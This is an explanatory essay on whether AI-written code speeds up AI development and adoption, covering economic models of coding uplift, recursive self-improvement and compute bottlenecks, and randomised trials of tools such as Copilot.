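# Does AI-written software speed up AI's own development and adoption? Theory, trials and field data

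## Two ways AI-written code could speed up AI

An AI coding tool uses a language model to suggest, write or change code. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next. Software developers were among the first professionals to use these models widely, and the companies that build AI use them too. Since people build AI largely by writing software, a tool that speeds up coding might also speed up AI.

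AI-written code could speed up AI in two ways. Faster coding helps researchers make better AI models sooner, which speeds up development. It also makes AI products cheaper to build and easier to fit into existing systems, so more people and firms adopt them. The size of both effects is disputed, partly because experienced developers in a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

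### Three generations of tools

The first AI coding tools to reach wide use were autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the developer types. If a developer starts a small piece of code named "add two numbers", the tool proposes the line that adds them, and the developer can accept or ignore it. Code editors could long complete names that already existed in the project, but a language model can write the new line. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, date the wide use of autocomplete from June 2022, when GitHub, the main website where developers store and share code, launched Copilot. After ChatGPT was released that November, many developers also copied code into and out of chatbots, but people use chatbots for so much else that Demirer and colleagues do not count them as a generation of coding tools.

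Interactive agents followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary words, then watches and approves changes while the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work when they fail. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude Code in its usual mode both work this way.

Autonomous agents came into use around May 2025, when GitHub launched one. A developer assigns a task, and the agent works on it unsupervised on a remote computer, then returns a proposed change. *Agentic Much?* (2026) dates the start of coding agents' rapid growth on GitHub slightly earlier, to March 2025. The line between supervised and autonomous agents has since blurred, because products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. A finding about "AI tools" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the researchers collected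 their data and how the developers were working.

### One small change, from issue to release

Becker and colleagues give a fix to pandas, a popular data analysis library, as an example of ordinary software work. Its function for computing correlations sometimes returned values above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Someone reported the fault as an *issue*, an entry in the project's public list of bugs to fix and features to add. A contributor then changed the function to replace any result above 1 with 1 and any result below −1 with −1.

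Developers save a change like this as a *commit*, a set of related edits with a short description, which they can later undo. The contributor then opens a *pull request* to ask that the commit be merged into the project's shared code. During *review*, another developer reads and tests the code and may ask for more work. In the pandas case, the reviewer asked whether other functions needed the same repair. Once the contributor has dealt with the comments, someone merges the pull request and closes the issue. Most users get the repair only with the next *release*, a packaged version of the software with its own number and a list of changes.

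Each generation of tools helps with different steps in this sequence. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. An interactive agent writes code across several files and also helps the developer prepare commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising the changes. An autonomous agent can produce the commits and the pull request itself. None of them handles the release, and a person normally has to review an agent's code before the project can use it.

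Before anyone writes code, somebody also has to decide whether the fault is worth fixing and what a good fix would be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe the whole job as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, execution, but that better models alone will not be enough to compress the other two. That forecast is contestable, but the distinction is useful either way, because faster execution can save at most the time that execution used to take.

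### The development route

Coding is one part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most of the coding falls under design, where a researcher testing a new training method has to write and debug a program to implement it, and often has to assemble a dataset as well. Researchers also use code at the later stages, for example to monitor a long training run or plot its results.

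In the development route, if code is ready sooner, experiments can start sooner, and a team can test more ideas in a year. Some of those ideas lead to better algorithms, which yield a more capable model. That model goes into the next coding tool, which can then speed up coding further.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this circle the core feedback loop. They describe its middle section in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For illustration, if each of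 three links had an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% improvement at the start would become a 0.125% improvement at the end (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125).

Several things could weaken a link. Experiments need computing power, so a team that finishes its programs sooner may just wait longer for machines. Agents may write excellent code but lack the judgment to tell which ideas are promising, in which case progress would be limited by people's time. Cunningham and colleagues add shortages of training data and of the computing power needed to train the final model and run the AI agents.

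### The adoption route

AI-written code could speed up adoption by making it cheaper for ordinary businesses to put AI to use. Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort incoming claims. The model already exists, but the insurer needs code that connects it to the claims database, screens for the staff, and tests that catch bad answers. This work is called integration. If AI coding tools make integration cheaper, projects that were not worth the money become worthwhile, more firms buy or build AI applications, and more people use AI.

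Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on how technologies spread, describes a sequence of invention (a language model), innovation (a product such as an AI code editor) and diffusion. Diffusion begins with early adopters, such as individuals who make simple apps with AI, and ends with organisations that adapt to the technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* splits this last stage into adoption, when people and firms choose a product, and diffusion proper, when they change their procedures, structures and rules to suit it. Coding tools act most directly on innovation, so our insurer can have its software in a month and then spend a year deciding who is responsible for a wrongly rejected claim.

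Even the coding part may speed up unevenly. In a Stanford lecture, the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggests that AI coding speeds up prototypes far more than production software, the kind that customers rely on. He expects the bottleneck to move to product management, which includes gathering feedback from users and deciding what to build. Cheaper coding also lowers the price of all software, and much of the extra software may contain no AI. The adoption route works only if some of the saving reaches AI applications.

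The two routes also reinforce each other. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in which greater output pays for more computing power and data collection, which could relieve some of the shortages on the development route. *Lab vs. Life* stresses that inventors need feedback from real use and that the early steps stall without it.

### Time, code, software and value

People who disagree about coding tools are often talking about different quantities. *Time per task* is how long someone needs for a piece of work with a fixed definition. Becker and colleagues measured this, and they state the effect of AI as

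(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

A result of −50% means tasks take half as long with AI, and +100% means they take twice as long. The paper calls a positive result a "slowdown", though it acknowledges that the word properly refers to speed.

A percentage change in time per task differs from the corresponding change in output per hour. A 60-minute task that takes 19% longer lasts 71.4 minutes, so a developer who used to finish 8 such tasks in an eight-hour day now finishes about 6.7. Speed has fallen by about 16%, because 1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84. When tasks take less time, the percentage gain in speed is larger than the percentage of time saved. For example, 20% less time means 25% more speed, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Careful work sometimes confuses the two measures too. Demirer and colleagues cite the METR trial as a 19% reduction in productivity, but 19% is the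 increase in time per task, and the matching fall in output per hour is about 16%.

The *amount of code*, measured in lines, commits or pull requests, is easier to count but also easier to misread. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can produce longer code that does the same thing, and that developers can split the same work into more pull requests. *Finished software* means releases and applications that users can install. A project abandoned before release can add a lot of code without adding any finished software.

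*Value* is what all this is worth to the person, the team or the firm. METR's (2026) report on its survey of technical workers gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The speed gain is large, but the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

A companion note by METR (2026) puts numbers on the difference. An engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The engineer keeps to four hours of each, so a day's output rises from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. The uplift, meaning the factor by which AI raises output, now depends on the comparison:

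- The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 6, a gain of 33%.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would once have taken 12, a gain of 50%.
- If value equals the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

METR shows that this order holds generally under some simplifying assumptions, with uplift on old tasks no greater than uplift in value, and uplift in value no greater than uplift on new tasks. The three measures can differ widely. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The order assumes that people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task, so it can fail when developers misjudge that help. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it faster "Cadillac tasks". They are the reason to be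 wary of reports that a week's work took an afternoon, because people might not have spent a week on that work without AI.

### How researchers measure the links

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. In an event study, they measure how the same people or projects change after adopting a tool, and compare that with the change in similar ones that have not adopted it. For example, in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) date a project's adoption from its first agent-written pull request, then track its monthly code output and quality warnings against those of matched projects.

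An event study can be biased by a selection effect, which arises when the people in the study differ systematically from those left out. Developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy and would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They go back a year because many of today's apparent non-adopters may be using AI without leaving a public trace.

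Both designs produce an estimate with a margin of error, which researchers usually give as a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. If the interval for a change in time includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

No single kind of evidence covers all of either route. METR's survey report compares the strengths of benchmarks, trials, usage data and surveys, and the table extends that comparison to the other sources relevant to the two routes.

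| Evidence | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) | What a tool can do, before the first link | May overstate how well it does in real work |
| Randomised trials | Faster coding, as time per task | Expensive, and hard to translate into wider effects |
| Event studies of code repositories | Code, pull requests and releases | Selection effects |
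| App-store records | Whether people use the finished software | Miss software that firms build for themselves |
| Surveys | Perceived time saved and value gained; who uses AI | People may misjudge the effect |
| AI companies' internal records | Research time, computing power, experiments | Outsiders see only what the companies publish |
| Economic models | How gains might pass along a whole route | Depend on uncertain estimates for each link |

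The later links are the hardest to observe. On the development route, Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and reveal little about how well AI generates or ranks research ideas. They want AI companies to track how researchers spend their time and what computing power is used for. The adoption route has more public data, but AI use also grows when models improve or prices fall, so a rise in users is not enough by itself to show that cheaper code attracted them.

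## What economic models predict when only coding gets faster

Suppose a researcher at an AI company works 40 hours a week, with 20 hours on coding and 20 on other tasks such as choosing ideas, interpreting results and reviewing colleagues' code. If an AI tool lets her code four times as fast, the same coding takes her 5 hours, while the other tasks still take 20. She now finishes a week's work in 25 hours, so her output rises by a factor of only 1.6 (40 ÷ 25).

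This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computer's work does little for the parts that stay slow. In symbols,

U = 1 ÷ (β/g + 1 − β)

Here U is the uplift in total output, β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, and g is the factor by which AI speeds coding up. β/g is the time coding now takes, and 1 − β is the time for everything else. U cannot exceed 1/(1 − β), which is 2 in this example, because the researcher would still need 20 hours for the other work even if the code appeared instantly.

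Amdahl's law assumes that each finished project needs the same amount of code and the same amount of everything else. Research is usually more flexible. Someone who can code quickly might run three versions of an experiment instead of spending a day working out which is best, so extra code replaces some of the thinking. How much this helps depends on how easily coding can replace other kinds of work.

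### The general formula

Economists measure that flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people use about σ% more code relative to other work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the standard formula with a constant elasticity to AI researchers:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

The symbols β, g and U mean what they did before. At σ = 0 the mix of work never changes, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Below 1, coding and other work are complements, so the slower one holds back the whole. Above 1 they are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The formula breaks down at exactly σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches

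U = g^β

which is the Cobb-Douglas case, the usual default in economics. METR's example of documents and pull requests, where value was the square root of one times the other, was a Cobb-Douglas case with β = 0.5.

The table applies these formulas to the researcher whose coding takes half her time and becomes four times as fast.

| σ | Uplift in total output | Share of time she then spends coding | Increase in code written | Uplift if coding took no time |
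|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.6 times | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 33% | 2.7 times | 4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 4 times | no limit |
| 2 | 2.5 | 80% | 6.4 times | no limit |

How the tool changes her week depends on σ. With σ = 0, she spends a fifth of her time coding because her other work now limits her output, while with σ = 2 she spends almost all her time coding. The amount of code can also grow much faster than her output. Kwa uses these formulas in reverse to infer researchers' uplift from the growth in Anthropic's code.

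The share of time spent coding is also the elasticity of total output with respect to coding speed. Before the tool, a 1% increase in coding speed raised output by about 0.5%. With the tool, the same increase adds only 0.2% if σ = 0. Under Cobb-Douglas it still adds 0.5%, however fast coding gets, so long-run predictions depend heavily on which of the two is assumed.

The table relies on two assumptions. Kwa's basic calculation assumes that AI affects only coding. If AI also made the researcher's other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would rise from 2.0 to about 2.3. The formula also assumes that people move their time to wherever it is worth most, which may be impossible in a team where some people write code and others review it. If σ is 0 and the reviewers cannot work any faster, four times as much code produces no extra finished software, rather than the 1.6 times as much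 that Amdahl's law implies, because the coders cannot spend their spare hours reviewing.

The formula also works for slowdowns. If coding takes 19% longer, as tasks did in METR's 2025 trial, then g is 1/1.19, or about 0.84. The researcher's 20 hours of coding become 23.8, the week's work takes 43.8 hours, and her total output falls by about 9% at σ = 0. Flexibility barely helps her, since the fall is still about 8% at σ = 2. People who assume different values of σ can therefore agree about the effect of a small slowdown and still disagree widely about a fourfold speed-up. METR timed whole issues, including reading and testing, so for somebody whose entire job consists of such issues, β is 1 and output falls by the full 16%.

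### Weak links

The last column of the table shows what economists call the weak-link argument. In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a product depends on many tasks, and doing one badly can ruin the value of the rest. Charles Jones and others have since used related models to study economic growth and AI. When tasks are complements, unlimited speed at some of them yields only a finite overall gain.

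That finite gain is (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)) for any σ below 1. In our example, it is 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5, and over 1,000 at σ = 0.9. One estimate from repository data puts σ at 0.25, which would limit the gain to about 2.5. We therefore can't conclude much from calling coding "a bottleneck" or "not the bottleneck" without some idea of σ.

The ceiling also rises steeply with the share of the job that gets faster. At σ = 0.5, it rises from 4 to 100 when that share grows from a half to nine-tenths. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same ceiling for a model in which AI performs a growing share of research tasks. Tadepalli objects that older growth models count research in interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first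 GPT models. If that is wrong, then a million copies of a good coding agent cannot replace one person with good research judgment either, and AI has to learn the remaining tasks before faster coding can have its full effect.

### From a researcher's output to AI progress

A researcher who is twice as productive does not make AI progress twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa converts one into the other with a rule that he attributes to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's own version appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about one of its models:

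speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of their present level. A labour value of 2 means that AI helps the company as much as if all its technical staff did everything twice as fast, including meetings and thinking. Doubling the number of staff would help less, because people duplicate each other's work and some research has to happen in sequence.

In Greenblatt's model, algorithmic progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55) if labour doubles and compute stays the same. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. Overall AI progress therefore becomes about 1.31 times as fast (⅔ × 1.46 + ⅓).

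In the worked example, coding becomes 4 times as fast, which makes the researcher 2 times as productive at σ = 1. If everybody at the company gains as much, algorithms improve 1.46 times as fast and AI as a whole improves 1.31 times as fast. With the other values of σ in the table, AI as a whole improves between 1.20 times (σ = 0) and 1.44 times (σ = 2) as fast. By the same calculation, coding that took 19% longer would slow AI progress by about 3%.

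The rule is one well-informed person's judgment, as Greenblatt himself says. He thinks labour's exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, in which case doubling labour would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of between 1.23 and 1.62. He expects the rule to fail if the inputs grow by much more than a factor of 30. The rule also describes the speed of progress at one moment and leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. By his figures, AI progress would double in speed once labour was about 5.3 times as fast, whereas he understands that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would require about 8 times.

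Computing power is also growing, and Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by the same rule speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of about 1.6. A year of chip purchases would then speed up AI research slightly more than doubling every employee's speed would.

### When the loop sustains itself

So far AI has given research a one-time speedup. A company whose progress is 1.31 times as fast could keep that pace without accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add enough research effort to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if it needs no growth in staff, chips or other inputs from outside this feedback loop.

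The main obstacle to such a speedup is that ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Nobody can make either discovery again, so the next improvement of the same size takes more work.

The *returns to research effort*, usually written r, measure how quickly this happens. r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do. If r = 1, each doubling leads to exactly one more, and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and fades if r is below 1.

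Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and no other obstacle slowed progress. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, and several of the other estimates have ranges that extend below 1.

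AI has not taken over all research, however, so Cunningham and colleagues add two more links. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They fill it in as follows.

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power for research. Since both grow at the same rate, r is about 1.
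2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Historically, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If Anthropic's engineers went from no uplift to a fourfold uplift over that time, the gain was about 9% per point.

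At 9% per point, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds nearly 50% to research effort. With r = 1, research effort would have to double to keep up the pace. Each round of improvement therefore supplies only about half of the extra effort needed for the next, and growth in staff and chips has to supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

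Their 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. It comes from engineers' own reports of a fourfold uplift, which is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper. The fourfold figure also describes only labour, while the condition concerns all research effort, including computing power. Under Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold labour uplift gives 2.15 times as much research, or about 5% per point.

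But the gain from the latest few points may be much larger than the average over all 16. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a future point may be worth more than a past one. The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates they collect has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would raise r to about 2.1 and cut the required gain from 15% per point to about 7%, so their own 9% would be enough. An estimate of 2.5-fold growth would raise the requirement to about 18%. I would not put much weight on whether the central figure falls above or below the threshold. Two of the researchers likewise call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

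Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually sustain themselves if staff and computing power stopped growing. He distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The trends sustain themselves only if the returns to both are sufficient. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

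Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it, which may not hold for judgments about what to research. His central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold of 1. When he varied the inputs within plausible ranges, 49% of 200,000 simulations met both conditions. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability, since the result depends on the ranges he chose. The more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Existing estimates also disagree most about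 efficiency.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each part uses half of the computing power, eliminating the computing power one part uses would only halve the total. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms instead of working hours. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Progress might then come in spurts, each ending when the easily checked part has little room left for improvement. A spurt could leave most of the economy unaffected if AI became much better at optimising algorithms but no better at the broader work other firms need.

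### Whether computing power is the binding limit

When a great deal of AI labour has to share a limited supply of chips, the outcome again depends on substitution, this time between research labour and the computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyse this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, more and better researchers can make up for scarce chips, and software alone might sustain an acceleration. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits how much research effort can achieve. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

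One attempt to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other, used spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this gives σ = 2.58, which means computing power and labour are strong substitutes. But the models also grew. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Measured this way, σ is about zero, which means extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

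Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they lacked direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The assumption is a particular problem for the finding of strong complements, because it determines the number of large experiments a company could run, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they were trying to measure.

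The better argument for a compute limit is that some algorithmic improvements evidently help only when there is a lot of computing power. Work reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for large models, against 1.5-fold for small ones. A company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore discover excellent methods that it could neither test properly nor exploit. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

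Companies also can't count on agents to find endless improvements that need no large experiments. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and clears the low-hanging fruit. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some gains cheaply, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing per run, while spending on human experts kept producing gains for longer. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small problem, so it is better evidence about the tools of mid-2026 than about any permanent limit.

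In a 2025 analysis published by Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson accept that fixed computing power and months-long training runs are real obstacles. But they argue that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient, so the same chips could support more experiments each year. Researchers can also predict some results for large models from very small ones, and a larger AI workforce might get better at this. Their argument is strongest where small experiments are informative, and the two sides disagree about how informative they are.

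In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the usual computing power but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect many fast automated researchers to make much more. I find this only partly convincing, because when labour and computing power are complements, slowing labour can reduce output a lot even if speeding it up adds little. For example, suppose the two have equal weight, σ = 0.5, and computing power is fixed. Slowing labour to a quarter of its present speed cuts research output by 60%. Quadrupling its speed adds 60%, and no increase in speed can more than double output.

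Algorithmic progress might also follow a different pattern under a compute limit than it has in the past. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because growing computing power made those methods the ones worth finding. Academic groups with small budgets already do some work on getting more out of small training runs. If chips became scarce, AI companies would have a strong incentive to do the same, though how much progress they would make is unknown.

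## Randomised trials that found developers faster with AI

Any wider speed-up from AI-written code depends first on how much faster people can code with AI, the factor g in the formulas above. The earliest careful estimates come from randomised trials that companies and researchers ran between 2022 and 2024, mostly with autocomplete tools. Most of these trials found a speed-up, but its size varied between trials, and the tools they tested are now several years old.

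### Timing a set task

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the public, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing website Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to the tool (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that reads a request for a page and returns either the page or the right error code. The researchers timed each participant from opening the assignment until the code first passed all 12 automatic tests. Participants earned between $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking over two and a half hours.

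Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The paper reports this as "55.8% faster", but 55.8% is the reduction in time. The Copilot group was about 2.3 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so the true speed-up could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 9 times. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the comparison leaves out the rest, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives. The finding still holds without the four people who took more than five hours, all of whom worked without Copilot.

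Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, wanted a task closer to a professional engineer's work. In the summer of 2024 they asked 96 Google engineers to add a service that records messages from a made-up product. The engineers started from ten files of unfamiliar code in Google's private codebase and also had to update the tests. Half of them used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a tool that edits a passage of code from a written instruction.

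The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114. If the AI features had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.038), which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But random assignment had left the two groups slightly uneven. In the AI group, 44% of engineers normally coded for at least five hours a day, against 28% in the other group, and people who coded that much were faster at the task anyway.

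After adjusting for coding hours, seniority and earlier use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI saved 21% of the time, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The p-value rises to 0.086. The Google engineers were probably faster with AI, but the trial doesn't rule out that AI made no difference. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the controlled experiments as showing speed-ups of 21–56%. The ends of that range are single estimates, each with a wide margin of error.

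Most smaller experiments also found that people programmed faster with AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes two such trials. In one, at ANZ Bank, about 100 participants solved short Python problems 42.3% faster with Copilot. In the other, 24 participants, only nine of them professional developers, met more of a task's requirements per minute with either Copilot or a chatbot than with web search. However, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman found no statistically significant difference in completion time in a 2022 lab experiment.

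### Counting output at work

The largest trials took place inside companies. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before their colleagues. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran these trials themselves to help decide whether to adopt the tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) then analysed the data. Because the developers were doing their normal jobs and had no shared task to time, the main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

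| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests among users | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | July – Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | Sept – Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Cui and colleagues report, and the combined figure gives more weight to the more precise estimates. Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero on its own. Even with nearly five thousand developers, the estimates are imprecise because pull requests are an erratic measure. Microsoft's developers, for example, completed none in 63% of weeks.

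Many developers also ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access had signed up after two weeks, and two reminder emails the following February raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore mix users with people who never opened the tool. Cui and colleagues correct for this by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in use that the offer caused. In Microsoft's first 29 weeks, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%. Their figures imply that about 18% of the group with access had adopted Copilot in a typical week of that period, so the effect on users was about 22% (3.9 ÷ 0.18). Their preferred estimate, which gives more weight to weeks when the gap in use was large, is the 27% in the table.

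This correction assumes that an offer has no effect on people who turn it down. It also estimates the gain only for developers who tried Copilot because of the offer, and those who didn't try it might have gained more or less. The intervals are so wide because dividing by a small number magnifies the noise along with the effect.

The combined estimate leaves out a fourth trial, a second experiment at Accenture that the company abandoned after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. Accenture had no record of who had used Copilot. Under cautious assumptions about use, that trial's estimate is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a margin of error nearly twice that size. Including it would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%. The study's registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024, after all the trials had ended, so it could not commit the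 researchers in advance to one measure or method. The choice of measure matters because commits rose by only 14%, which was not statistically significant.

The same data allow a rare check on studies without random assignment. Cui and colleagues also used an event-study comparison of adopters with non-adopters, and estimated that pull requests rose 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture. The randomised estimates were 27% and 18%, but they are too imprecise to prove the non-randomised ones wrong. Still, the non-randomised estimate was lower at Microsoft and higher at Accenture, so there is no simple rule for correcting such estimates.

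### Do less experienced developers gain more?

Cui and colleagues report larger gains for less experienced developers, and many accounts repeat this, but the difference could easily be chance. At Microsoft, recent hires increased their output by 27–39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving staff by 8–13% (p = 0.21 for the difference in pull requests). The difference is statistically significant only when everyone with access to Copilot, whether or not they used it, is compared with everyone without access. Recent hires were more likely to take up the tool, so they may have gained more in that comparison because more of them used it.

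The trials that used set tasks do not settle whether AI helps less or more experienced developers more. In Peng and colleagues' trial, freelancers with fewer years of experience seemed to save more time, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the Google trial, more senior engineers seemed to gain more, but that pattern could easily be due to chance. Paradis and colleagues, who ran the Google trial, suggest that AI could not yet close a skill gap on a task as complex as theirs. Many people in AI research are highly skilled, so it would be risky to assume that either pattern holds there.

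### Why set tasks and workplaces give different answers

With Copilot, the freelancers completed about 2.3 times as many tasks per hour, while the company developers completed 1.26 times as many pull requests per week.

Part of the explanation is that developers do much more than write code. By Amdahl's law, a tool that makes coding 2.26 times as fast would raise total output by 26% if coding took up 37% of the working week and the tool helped with nothing else. Nobody measured that share in these trials, so the calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

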